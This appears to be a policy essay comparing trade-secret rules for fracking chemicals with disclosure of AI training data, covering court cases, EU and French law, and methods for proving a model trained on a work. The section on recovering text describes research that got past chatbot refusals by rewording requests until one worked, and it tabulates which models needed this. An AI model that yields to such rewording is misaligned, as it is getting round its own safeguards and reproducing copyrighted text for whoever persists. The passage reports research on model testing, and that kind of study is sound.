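The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the ingredients qualified as trade secrets. In January 2015, after more than three years, the parties settled without a final ruling on any chemical. The commission agreed to demand fuller justifications from companies for later secrecy claims.

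Under the first approach, the supervisor's decision would have stood unless it was plainly unreasonable. A legislature that creates an AI regulator will face the same choice. Deferring to the regulator makes sense if it has examined the evidence closely, as EPA is now supposed to do, but much less sense if it has merely accepted what the company wrote.

### When a court or authority weighs the secret

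A 2025 European case involved a more direct conflict between a company's secrets and one person's right to information. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too weak. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet gave her some information but said it could not give more because of its trade secrets.

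The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on February 27, 2025 that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. The company did not have to give her the algorithm, which would probably not have helped her.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The EU Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because national law cannot decide every case in advance.

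Having an authority review secrecy claims takes the decision away from the company without making the secret public. It also allows partial disclosure. For example, the authority might release the factors that counted against a customer but keep their exact weights confidential.

The ruling concerns the GDPR right to an explanation of automated decisions, so it does not let a photographer demand a list of a model's training images. The AI Office, which enforces the EU's training-data summaries, does not have to follow the same procedure. But the Court's reasoning would fit a dispute in which a developer refuses to tell a rightsholder whether it scraped her website. An official could check the crawl records and tell her, and the developer would not have to publish the rest of its list.

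Weighing claims case by case is slow and expensive, and courts can be slow even when they only need to read the documents. In a lawsuit the Environmental Defense Fund filed against EPA in 2020, a judge ordered the agency to produce about 84 unredacted new-chemical notices by March 23, 2026, under a protective order that limits who may see them. Steptoe reports that EPA missed the deadline and asked for a delay because the chemical company Arkema had sued ten days earlier to keep its notices out of the case. Arkema argued that the order was too broad and did not protect its secrets well enough.

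### What routine review would require for AI

An AI regulator would have far fewer claimants than EPA. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* expected the agency to deal with about 1,100 firms under its 2023 rules on secrecy claims under TSCA, whereas perhaps 20 AI developers would file anything substantial. But each developer's filing could contain many separate claims, covering dataset names, licensing partners, quantities, filters and raters' instructions, and most would change with each new model.

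EPA's *Fees for the Administration of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) estimates that reviewing claims would take 16.4 full-time staff and $2.95 million a year, or $180,000 for each staff member. Between the 2020 and 2025 counts, the agency made about 1,900 final determinations a year, which implies roughly two working days per determination. This figure is approximate because the staffing number is an estimate of need and the agency changed its counting method between the two counts.

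If 20 developers each filed five times a year, for new models and major updates, and each filing contained 30 secrecy claims, the regulator would receive 3,000 claims a year. The table shows what the regulator would need if each reviewer worked 230 days a year at EPA's cost.

| Approach | Claims reviewed | Days per claim | Reviewers | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every claim in every filing | 3,000 | 2 | 26 | $4.7 million |
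| Review only the fifth that are new or changed | 600 | 2 | 5 | $0.9 million |
| The same, with more time for technical questions | 600 | 5 | 13 | $2.3 million |

The number of claims and the share that would be new are guesses, but the comparison between the rows is more reliable. A regulator that carried over its earlier decisions for unchanged datasets would need a small fraction of the staff required to review every claim again, if developers gave each dataset a permanent code so reviewers could recognize it.

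Salaries would probably be higher than EPA's, because people who can judge whether a filtering method is common knowledge can also work for the companies that file the claims. The regulator would also need secure computers. EPA expected to spend $4.87 million a year on information systems for TSCA confidentiality, more than on the reviewers, and most of that cost would remain with 20 claimants instead of 1,100. A total budget of $5 million to $10 million a year seems plausible. That is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, and developers could cover it through fees.

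Delay would be a bigger problem than cost. Under a 90-day deadline like TSCA's, the regulator might not rule on a model's data until the developer was about to release the next version. The regulator could reduce the delay by asking for secrecy claims about datasets before training ends, and by deciding in advance which kinds of information never qualify as trade secrets, as California did with the names of fracking chemicals.

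Lawsuits are the other risk. A chemical company may not think keeping one chemical name secret is worth a court case, but an AI developer that expects copyright suits could contest every denial. A small agency might then approve doubtful secrecy claims to avoid the legal expense. EPA's estimate includes the cost of lawyers to defend its decisions, and an AI regulator would probably need proportionately more of them.

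## Checking whether disclosures are true

An official who rejects a secrecy claim can make a company name what it hid, but the name may be wrong. Readers can see that a line marked "proprietary" leaves something out, but they can't tell that an entry is false until somebody checks it. Canada's officers check the whole safety sheet as well as the secrecy claim, and they found errors on most of the sheets.

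Fracking disclosures had problems with both secrecy and accuracy from the start, although early press coverage focused mostly on secrecy. *A Red Flag On Disclosure Of Hydraulic Fracturing Chemicals* (Anderson, 2012) reports that Environmental Defense Fund staff found both in the forms for Texas wells from July 2012. Companies had claimed 29% of the distinct chemicals as trade secrets, and 29% of the CAS numbers they listed did not exist.

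### Wrong numbers and empty boxes

Software can catch many of these errors because the last digit of a CAS number is calculated from the others. Each of the other digits is multiplied by its position, counting from the right, and the last digit of the CAS number is the final digit of the sum. For methanol, 67-56-1, the sum is 6×1 + 5×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 = 61, so the last digit should be 1. If a clerk types 67-65-1, the sum is 62, which doesn't match the last digit.

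A number can pass this test and still belong to the wrong chemical. Open-FF's *Holes in FracFocus* (2024) mentions five forms that list the proppant as 50-28-2, the number for estradiol, a human sex hormone. Open-FF suspects a prank, since the number doesn't resemble that of any common fracking ingredient. The 29% figure for Texas includes only numbers that did not exist, so the true error rate was probably higher.

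Other FracFocus entries have no usable CAS number. By June 2024, 16,674 records gave a quantity but no CAS number, and some operators had typed dummy codes such as 0000-00-0. The blanks included 451 entries for the main fluid in the well, weighing about 18 billion pounds in total. Most of that was presumably water, but the names suggested it also contained other things.

In its first two years the registry did little to stop this. Konschnik and colleagues found that its software flagged an impossible date or a well outside North America, but apparently accepted CAS numbers that did not exist. An operator could withdraw a form to correct a mistake, but if it did not resubmit the form within 90 days, the system deleted the whole disclosure. Many newer forms also carried a notice that the operator was not responsible for inaccurate information from suppliers, although several states held it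 responsible for the whole list.

A form can also omit an ingredient without showing that anything is missing. Operators often copied their lists from safety sheets, which do not have to name non-hazardous ingredients. Open-FF cites Plexsurf 251E, whose safety sheet lists three ingredients that make up 32% to 46% of the product. The rest may be harmless, or even water, but a reader of the form would not know that it exists.

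Disclosures of waste water from older wells, which companies increasingly reuse for fracking, have a similar problem. On 6,811 forms, operators listed this water only as water. On about 120 Texas forms from 2018 and 2019, operators also reported benzene, at 0.1% of the waste water. These forms account for 99% of the benzene by weight on FracFocus. Published analyses of such water often find benzene, so many of the other operators were probably pumping it too, but the companies that reported it look like the worst polluters.

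### How outsiders clean the data

Open-FF starts from the registry's bulk download and adds corrections and warnings. It automatically calculates each ingredient's weight from its percentage and the volume of water. About half of the records also include a weight that the company entered, and Open-FF compares the two. The calculated weights are upper limits because companies report the highest percentage in a supplier's range.

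Somebody still has to decide what each faulty CAS number was meant to be. A number with two digits swapped is easy to repair if the ingredient's name is next to it, but a dummy code next to "surfactant" is not. Open-FF labels such records as ambiguous instead of guessing. According to Open-FF, each decision also has to make sense for future data, because new forms keep arriving.

Comparing forms exposes errors that no single form would show. Operators reported the contents of one product, Plexsurf 240e, in at least 40 different ways. One version, used on 58 forms, includes an alkoxylated alcohol at 15% that is missing from the seven other most common versions. The recipe may have changed at some point, but probably not 40 times. Outsiders can't make this comparison with systems-approach forms, so a format that protects formulas also makes mistakes harder to find. They could at least check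 Colorado's lists against FracFocus.

Old copies of disclosures can also reveal later changes. The nonprofit SkyTruth copied thousands of early forms from the registry's website in 2012, when it offered no bulk download. In the blog post *Connecting a huge PDF library with a bulk download*, Open-FF's founder worried that companies had since changed some of those forms without leaving any record, and he began checking about 35,000 of them. A regulator could avoid the need for such checks by keeping every version of a disclosure with its date.

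These comparisons can show that two statements disagree or that one is impossible, but they can't prove what went down a well. If every supplier and operator reported the same false ingredient, Open-FF's comparisons would not reveal the error.

### Testing the water

Laboratories can check disclosure forms against the water that comes back up a fracked well. Some researchers estimate that 30% to 70% of the chemicals in fracking fluid return to the surface within months, mixed with salty water from the rock. If a chemist finds a synthetic additive in that water and no form mentions it, the forms are incomplete.

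The usual tests look only for substances chosen in advance, so they could miss an undisclosed chemical. A broader method separates everything in the sample and compares each compound with a library of known ones. Llewellyn and colleagues (2015) used it in Pennsylvania after water in several households' wells began to foam near new gas wells. They found traces of 2-butoxyethanol, a solvent that Colorado later banned from fracking fluid, in one household's water and in wastewater from gas wells in the same rock formation.

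The researchers could not prove which operation caused the contamination. Drilling, fracking and a leaking waste pit were all possible sources, and the researchers wrote that samples of the companies' fluids might have let them identify the right one. Even a good laboratory needs something to compare its results with, and usually only the company has it. Benzene in waste water is even harder to interpret, because it also occurs naturally in oil and gas.

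### Testing whether a model saw a text

Most AI models do not keep a copy of their training data that a user could open. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the training text better. Membership inference uses this effect to try to determine whether a passage was in the training data. The tester measures how well the model predicts each word of the passage and asks whether it does better than it would without training on that passage.

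It is difficult to tell from a model's predictions whether a passage was in its training data, because a model will predict a familiar proverb or a standard legal notice well whether or not a particular copy was included. The most careful method is to train many similar models, some with the passage and some without, and compare how well they predict it.

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested how well such attacks can tell whether a text was in a model's training data, using models with up to a billion weights. It measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a text the model saw above one it did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In realistic conditions, the scores stayed below 0.7. Training the same model again could also reverse many of the verdicts on individual passages.

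A test that scores just under 0.7 is of little use to an individual author. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, 1,000 of which a developer used for training. If the test catches 15% of the used articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it would flag 150 correctly and 450 by mistake, so three out of four accusations would be false. Outsiders would struggle to do even that well on a leading commercial model, because they can't afford to train comparison models of that size.

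Many of the more promising results came from flawed tests. Researchers often compared old texts from a model's training data with texts too new to be in it, so a method could do well just by guessing each text's age. In 2024 Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that methods like this, which never used the model, beat the published methods on the usual benchmarks. Newer benchmarks try to remove such clues. One of them, *OLMo-Detect* (2026), uses the OLMo models, whose developer published the training data, so researchers can check the answers against it.

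Puerto and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that tests of whether texts were in a language model's training data succeed only when they pool evidence from several documents. A newspaper with a large archive could use such a test, but an illustrator with a dozen drawings probably could not.

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) applied the idea to a commercial dispute. The researchers gave OpenAI's models multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was an exact passage from a book and the wrong ones were paraphrases. They used 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which one of them founded. For passages behind a paywall, GPT-4o scored 0.82, and the smaller GPT-4o mini scored about 0.5. The test needs no access beyond an ordinary account. But the researchers accepted that users could have pasted the passages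 into ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI copied the books itself.

Membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text, cannot yet give a court a reliable error rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued that measuring how often a test wrongly accuses a developer would require a version of the same model trained without the text, which nobody outside the company can produce. They recommended instead recovering the text itself from the model or planting a random marker in the text before training.

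### Recovering text from a model

A chatbot cannot plausibly recite several pages of a novel word for word by luck. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether four commercial models would recite books. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, then kept asking for more. If a model refused, they tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. They counted only long passages that nearly matched the original.

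| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Did they have to get around refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The 4% for GPT-4.1 partly measures how well OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, because it eventually declined to continue. The figure therefore does not show that OpenAI used less of the book. Anyone who repeats the test should switch off web search, since a model that can look up a page may quote text it never trained on.

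Famous books are the easiest to recover because many copies and quotations of them are online. Cooper and colleagues (2025) studied models with public weights, which let them calculate the probability of each passage directly instead of relying on a chatbot's output. They found that most models had not memorized most of the books they tested, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few, including the first Harry Potter book and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

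Text recovered from a model is strong evidence that the work was in its training data, but a failure to recover text is little evidence that the work was absent. Recovered text also doesn't show which copy the developer used, which may decide a lawsuit. A pirated file, a library scan and a fan's website could all leave the same sentences in the model.

### Planting a marker

An author can prepare for a dispute by hiding a random string in a text before publishing it. Suppose she generates 1,000 such strings, publishes one chosen at random, and keeps the other 999 private. If a model was not trained on the text, the chance that it assigns the published string the highest probability is 1 in 1,000. Because the choice was random, this method has a known false positive rate, unlike ordinary membership inference.

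Authors can plant made-up sentences in their books and test whether a model was trained on them, but the test often detects nothing. Meeus and colleagues (2024) tried this with a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect sentences repeated 100 times. For longer sequences repeated 1,000 times, the test reached an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. Few authors would repeat a made-up sentence 1,000 times in a book, and a developer that removes duplicates before training might delete most of the copies.

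Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) proposed a subtler marker in *STAMP Your Content*. A writer produces several rewordings of a text, each with its own hidden statistical pattern, then publishes one and keeps the rest private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published wording, it probably trained on it. The method detected four sets of test questions that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it. However, it requires many passages to compare, and the writer has to accept a reworded text. It also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which some companies do not provide.

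Markers don't help with works that are already online. The European Parliament has nevertheless suggested that developers leave rightsholders' watermarks intact and provide tools to search for them in training data. That would make detection much easier, but only if developers cooperated.

### Records and proofs of training

Developers could also make their own records easier to trust. The simplest way is to compute a hash of every file before training. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the developer publishes one combined hash for the whole collection, it can later prove to an inspector that any given file belonged to the original set. If it adds or removes files afterwards, the collection will no longer match the published hash.

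This fixes the list but does not prove it is complete, because a developer could train on a pirated collection and leave it out of the record. An inspector can look for such omissions by repeating part of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) designed a procedure in which the developer hands over its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. The inspector reruns selected stretches and checks that they lead from one saved copy to the next. Unrecorded data should make the results diverge. Their checks caught every cheating method they tested from earlier research, though a determined company might invent new ones.

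The procedure reveals the data to the inspector, which companies want to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this by letting a developer prove mathematically that a particular dataset produced a particular model without showing either of them. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built such a system and needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and leading models are thousands of times larger. Some later designs are faster because they prove only that a model is linked to an approved dataset, not that each step was done correctly, but they can't rule out that the developer also used other data.

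| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Word probabilities, and ideally similar models for comparison | Weak evidence of use for one text, stronger for a large collection |
| Recovering text | Often just an ordinary account, though weights help | Strong evidence that the text was used |
| Planted markers | A marker published before collection, and usually word probabilities | Evidence of use, with a known error rate |
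| Published hashes | The developer's cooperation | The list has not changed since the developer recorded it |
| Rerunning or proving the training | The developer's cooperation, data and saved models | The listed data produced this model |

Only the methods in the last row could show that a list is complete, and it is not yet practical for outsiders to demand them for the largest models. Without these methods, outsiders can catch a developer using something it did not list but cannot confirm that nothing else is missing, and a chemist checking a fracking disclosure faces much the same limit.

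### Inspection by court order

Lawsuits already give some outsiders access to the data itself. In American civil cases each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery, and judges use confidentiality orders to protect trade secrets.

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 with a complaint that included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. The examples were good evidence that OpenAI had used them, but did not show how many articles it had taken in total. In 2024 the company gave lawyers and experts for the *Times* and other newspapers two virtual machines (computers simulated on OpenAI's own systems) to search its training data. Authors in a separate suit got stricter terms, under which they could inspect data at an office in San Francisco on a computer with no internet connection, after signing a confidentiality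 agreement and giving up their recording devices.

The newspapers' team spent more than 150 hours searching in November 2024. On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. The company recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names. Without these, the newspapers could not use the material to show where their articles had appeared, and they had to redo a week's work. The newspapers' lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a settings change the newspapers had asked for.

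The searchers depended on the company for their machines, their tools and the layout of the data, and the company had little reason to make the work fast. They also could not search two collections of books from Library Genesis, a pirate library, because OpenAI had deleted them in 2022, before these suits began. The plaintiffs had to fight for internal messages about the deletion instead. Most of what the searchers found has stayed confidential because the court orders protect OpenAI's secrets.

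*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, put far more on the public record. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup set out what discovery had revealed about Anthropic's books:

- In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, with about 196,000 pirated books.
- In June 2021 the company took at least five million copies from Library Genesis.
- In July 2022 it took at least two million more from another pirate site.
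- It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 works. Authors could search a list of the works by title.

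That list is the closest any large developer has come to a full disclosure of titles, and it took a lawsuit to get it. But it names the books that Anthropic downloaded and that met the conditions for payment, such as timely registration with the US Copyright Office. The company trained on selections from its library, so some listed books may never have been used for training.

Who could benefit also depended on how good the records were. The judge let authors sue as a group over the two big pirate libraries, which came with catalogues, but not over Books3, where it was harder to match files to books. Authors were worse off where the company's data was messier, which weakens a developer's incentive to keep good records.

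Discovery is the most powerful check available because it can reach emails and purchase records as well as data. It is also the most expensive, and a judge normally allows it only after the plaintiff has shown some reason to think the developer used the work. A rightsholder may be unable to show this without the records that discovery would provide.

### Presuming that a work was used

France and the European Parliament have both considered changing who bears the burden of proof. Senator Laure Darcos and several colleagues introduced the French bill in December 2025, after talks between rightsholders and AI companies had failed. According to the Senate's summary, they hoped it would push the two sides to make deals. The Senate passed it unanimously on April 8, 2026.

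Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication made this plausible. The indication could concern how the provider developed or deployed the system, or what the system produced. The provider could then present evidence that it had not used the work. The rule would also apply to pending cases.

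The Conseil d'Etat's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises France's legislature on the legality of bills, found no conflict with the constitution or EU law. It noted that only the developer has the information, and that trade secrecy may protect it, so the bill would make the contest more equal. Its examples of what could count as an indication include a system's answers, technical studies, a company's public statements, and facts revealed by forced disclosure in foreign courts. A French novelist might therefore be able to rely on a book's appearance in the American settlement list.

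The opinion stresses that the court would presume use, not infringement. An author who won on the presumption could still lose the case, because an exception in EU law lets developers mine lawfully accessible text and data unless the rightsholder has opted out.

Suppose an image generator produces a picture almost identical to one of our illustrator's drawings. Under the bill, she would show the court both images. The developer could ask for an independent expert, who would search its stored data under rules that protect trade secrets. If the expert found no copy, the presumption would probably fail. If the developer had kept no searchable records, it would have little evidence to defend itself, so the rule would give developers a reason to keep good records.

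*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion column in Journal du Net, argued that this requires impossible proof that something did not happen, and that it would lead to many more lawsuits and put French AI companies at a disadvantage. The objection is fair for older models whose data no longer exists, especially because the bill would apply to pending cases. It is weaker for new models, because a company that knows the rule in advance can keep the evidence it needs. Even then, a search for exact copies could miss a cropped image or a translated chapter.

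Members of the National Assembly, the lower house, proposed several ways to narrow the bill:

- Thevenot (2026), in *Amendement N° AC15*, thought that one indication was too low a standard and wanted several serious ones that agreed with each other.
- Bothorel, in *Amendement N° AC8*, wanted the presumption to apply only if the rightsholder had already opted out.
- Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have exempted providers that comply with the EU's transparency rules, to avoid adding a national burden to a European one.

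The exemption for compliant providers would be the most damaging to authors. A developer can fill in the European form correctly without naming most of its sources, so a completed form is poor evidence that the developer did not use a particular drawing. Thevenot's standard is easier to defend, although the Conseil d'Etat had already pointed out that the judge would weigh all the evidence from both sides and that a single indication could consist of several facts. Ludmann (2026) went in the other direction in *Amendement N°AC5*, which would let an author question the provider of a system that had closely imitated the author's style. If the provider did not reply within 60 days, the presumption would apply.

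The Assembly's culture committee kept the Senate's wording in June, but the deputies ran out of time before reaching the bill. In November the committee backed a compromise amendment, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. According to Boero (2026), in *Les Français privés de certaines IA*, the French developer Mistral and the trade body Afnum still opposed the bill, and industry groups warned, without giving examples, that some AI models might leave France. The far-right National Rally then proposed a series of further changes, which Burnod (2026), in *PPL Darcos*, described as an attempt to slow the bill down. On November 19 the deputies ran out of time again. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) reported no vote, so the bill has passed only one house.

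The European Parliament's version depends more directly on disclosure. Its resolution of March 10, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the Commission to propose a presumption that would apply when a provider has not fully met its transparency duties. The provider could rebut it, but if the rightsholder won, the provider would also pay the reasonable legal costs. The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026), but it has no legal force.

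An earlier draft would have given the provider no chance to rebut the presumption. COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for the public domain, called the final wording, which allows rebuttal, more proportionate in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026). The change matters because, without it, a company could have to pay for a work that it could prove it never used.

The duty that triggers the presumption is the harder problem. The resolution calls for an itemized list of every protected work in the training data, and states that identifying such content does not by itself reveal a trade secret. Copyright arises automatically, so the list would have to include most of the web pages, photographs and forum posts that a developer had collected, possibly billions of entries. Hardly any developer of a large model could comply in full, so the presumption would apply to nearly all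 of them. A trigger based on the existing European form would be more workable. It would still be significant, since none of the four large developers compared earlier had listed the websites it scraped.

The European Commission has not taken up the proposal. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026), it promised to investigate ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and to consider other ways for them to obtain information. It did not commit to a presumption, and pointed instead to the public summaries and its voluntary procedure for questions about particular websites.

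## Confidential access for regulators, doctors and researchers

The European Parliament's itemized list would show everyone what a developer trained on, while the existing public summaries show very little. As a middle course, a law can require a company to give the details only to people who must keep them secret. Chemical law has done this since the 1980s for doctors, officials and some researchers, and the EU's AI Act does it for regulators.

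### Getting the name of a secret chemical

Suppose a pipe bursts at the dye factory described earlier and sprays a worker with the amine whose name the factory withholds. Under the rules in EPA's *EPCRA Section 323* (2022), the factory must immediately give the name to a doctor or nurse who asks for it after deciding that this is a medical emergency and that the name will help. The factory may demand a written statement of need and a confidentiality agreement only afterwards.

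Three months later the worker comes back with a cough. The emergency is over, so the doctor must now apply in writing, explain why she suspects the amine matters, and sign the agreement before she learns anything. The factory must then reply "promptly", which the statute does not define.

Section 323 also allows some research. Doctors, toxicologists and epidemiologists who work for the local government, or under contract to it, can ask for a chemical's name to measure a neighbourhood's exposure, monitor residents' health or study the chemical's effects.

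eCFR's *Disclosure of Trade Secret Information to Health Professionals* limits what the company can put in the agreement. It may provide for legal remedies if the doctor breaks her promise, but it may not make her post a penalty bond. However, she must promise not to release the name "under any circumstances" unless the agreement or the company allows it. A careful doctor would therefore check the wording before telling a colleague, or even the patient.

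The workplace hazard rule, 29 CFR 1910.1200(i), lets manufacturers leave a chemical's name or exact concentration off the safety sheets they write for workers, but they must still describe the hazards. In an emergency, the manufacturer must give the treating doctor the name at once. OSHAcademy's training material explains that, outside emergencies, workers and their representatives can request the information as well as health professionals, so a union can apply. EC&M's *Hazard Communication System Citation Prevention* notes that the request must be in writing and meet one of seven listed needs, which include treating a patient and choosing protective equipment. A company that refuses must give its reasons in writing within 30 days, and the applicant can take the refusal to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency.

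Under TSCA, the doctor asks EPA instead of the company, a route Congress opened in 2016. EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018) covers ordinary requests. EPA's companion guide for emergencies extends access to poison control centres, police officers and firefighters, who can telephone at any hour. According to EPA's *Requesting Access to CBI under TSCA*, people can ask for production figures, manufacturing details and the company's name as well as chemical names.

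| | EPCRA section 323 | Workplace rule | TSCA section 14(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hands over the secret | The plant | The employer, manufacturer or importer | EPA |
| Who may ask outside an emergency | Health professionals treating a patient, and local-government health staff or contractors | Health professionals serving exposed workers, workers and their representatives | Treating doctors and nurses, government health and environmental staff, and governments enforcing a law |
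| Speed outside an emergency | "Promptly" | A refusal must come within 30 days | After 15 days' notice to the company |
| Speed in an emergency | Immediately | Immediately | By telephone if necessary, and EPA tells the company afterwards |
| May the doctor tell the patient? | If the agreement or the company allows it | If the agreement or the company allows it | Yes |

TSCA has the clearest terms. A person who wilfully leaks a secret obtained under TSCA or EPCRA can go to prison for up to a year. A doctor who learns a chemical's name through the workplace rule risks civil damages for leaking it, and LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets* warns medical staff that they can be liable even if they never signed a confidentiality agreement.

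None of these laws gives an independent academic a right to the names. An epidemiologist at a university would need a contract with a local government, a job with a public agency or a role in looking after the workers concerned.

### The dispute over Pennsylvania's Act 13

Pennsylvania's 2012 oil and gas law, Act 13, let companies withhold the identities of fracking chemicals and set conditions for telling doctors. Outside an emergency, a doctor had to sign a confidentiality agreement and state in writing that she needed the information to diagnose or treat an individual. In an emergency, a spoken promise was enough until there was time for the paperwork. Opponents called these terms a "physician gag rule".

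Mehernosh Khan, a doctor, challenged the law along with several towns and an environmental group. A lower court dismissed his claim in 2012 because he had never asked a company for a chemical's name and so could not show that the law had obstructed him. As WHYY's *Supreme Court sends Act 13 'doctor gag rule' challenge back* reports, the state's highest court let his claim proceed and returned the case. The lower court then upheld the confidentiality terms in 2014. It reasoned that doctors already keep medical records confidential, so they could share a chemical's name with other doctors and record it in a patient's file.

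The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected that reading in *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2016). The statute did not mention sharing, and the company could draft the agreement to forbid the doctor from telling other doctors or the patient. A state board was supposed to write rules for these agreements but had not done so. Even in an emergency, a doctor could use the chemical's name only for the "health needs" she had mentioned, which was awkward if she then discovered a different problem. The law also had no equivalent of EPCRA's research route, so epidemiologists could not use the information to study gas workers or people living near wells.

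The court struck down the terms as a "special law", but did not rule that such terms violate doctors' rights. Pennsylvania's constitution has restricted special laws since the 1870s, when voters were angry about legislators doing favours for railways and other industries. The court accepted that the state could protect the industry's trade secrets. But many other industries use chemicals, and the state could not explain why this one needed terms that no other industry had.

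A law that applied the same terms to every industry might therefore have survived. The court's criticism of unclear wording also applies in part to EPCRA, whose confidentiality agreements can restrict what a doctor tells the patient. The court struck down both provisions entirely, which removed the companies' state-law duty to inform doctors along with the restrictions on doctors, though doctors could still use the federal rules.

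In Colorado, the head of the oil and gas regulator responded to the same fear with a letter assuring doctors that they could share trade-secret information to treat patients and protect public health, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Colorado Doctors Assured They Can Share Fracking Info To Help Patients*. The letter probably reassured many doctors, but a statutory exception, like TSCA's for patients, is safer because a later official cannot withdraw it.

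### How often anyone asks

Very few people seem to use confidential access. EPA's *Expanded Access to TSCA Confidential Business Information*, a statement from 2022, forecast six requests a year under TSCA: two from governments, three from professionals in ordinary situations and one in an emergency. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the same total. These are forecasts, but EPA had lowered its 2022 figure based on experience, so the true number is unlikely to be much higher.

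Nobody can say how many requests doctors have made under EPCRA or the workplace rule, because doctors ask companies directly and neither rule requires anyone to report the requests.

Paperwork may be one reason for the low numbers. EPA estimates that an ordinary request under TSCA takes a doctor or official about 12 hours, including reading the guidance, preparing the statement and protecting the information. A doctor also has to suspect that a secret chemical is involved before she can ask about it, and she may not know that she has the right to ask. But the hazard information on a safety sheet is often enough to treat a patient, in which case low use would be no cause for concern. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations are correct.

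Access can fail when people need it. In 2008 a gas worker arrived at a hospital in Durango, Colorado, soaked in drilling fluid, and the nurse who helped him, Cathy Behr, nearly died of organ failure. One of her doctors asked the worker's employer what the fluid contained, but the company refused to tell him, even though the workplace rule already entitled treating doctors to such information in an emergency.

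In June 2014 a fire at a fracking site in Monroe County, Ohio, caused more than 30 explosions and sent chemicals into a stream that feeds the Ohio River, killing about 70,000 fish. "We knew there was something toxic in the water," an official at the scene later said, according to a story summarized by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Federal and state environmental officials waited five days for a full list of the chemicals, according to the Natural Resources Defense Council's post *Halliburton takes 5 days to provide chemical information at Ohio fracking explosion*. Halliburton had given information to another state agency after two days, but that agency reportedly did not pass it on.

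An Illinois rule would shorten such delays. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 62* requires the operator to post at the well the name and telephone number of someone who knows the chemicals and is available day and night. In an emergency, a health professional can get trade secrets from the state agency or the company. Illinois was unusual, since McFeeley (2014) found that few states made sure doctors and emergency responders could get everything they might need.

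### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Article 53 of the AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models keep technical documentation for the AI Office, separate from the summary they publish. It must cover the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and any methods for detecting unsuitable sources and bias. Developers of open-source models are exempt from keeping this documentation unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to classify it as posing a systemic risk.

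The developer keeps this file until the AI Office asks for it. Article 91 lets the Commission, through the AI Office, request the file and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is false or incomplete. The Office can talk informally with the developer first. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Office can ask the Commission to make a request.

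Article 92 also lets the Office test a model, or appoint outside experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate systemic risks. The developer must then provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code.

Article 92 does not mention training data. For high-risk systems, a separate category that includes software for sorting job applicants, the Act gives authorities full access to the training datasets when they need it. The Office could probably still obtain a list of datasets, or a sample of their contents, as "additional information" under Article 91, but a developer could dispute how much of this is necessary.

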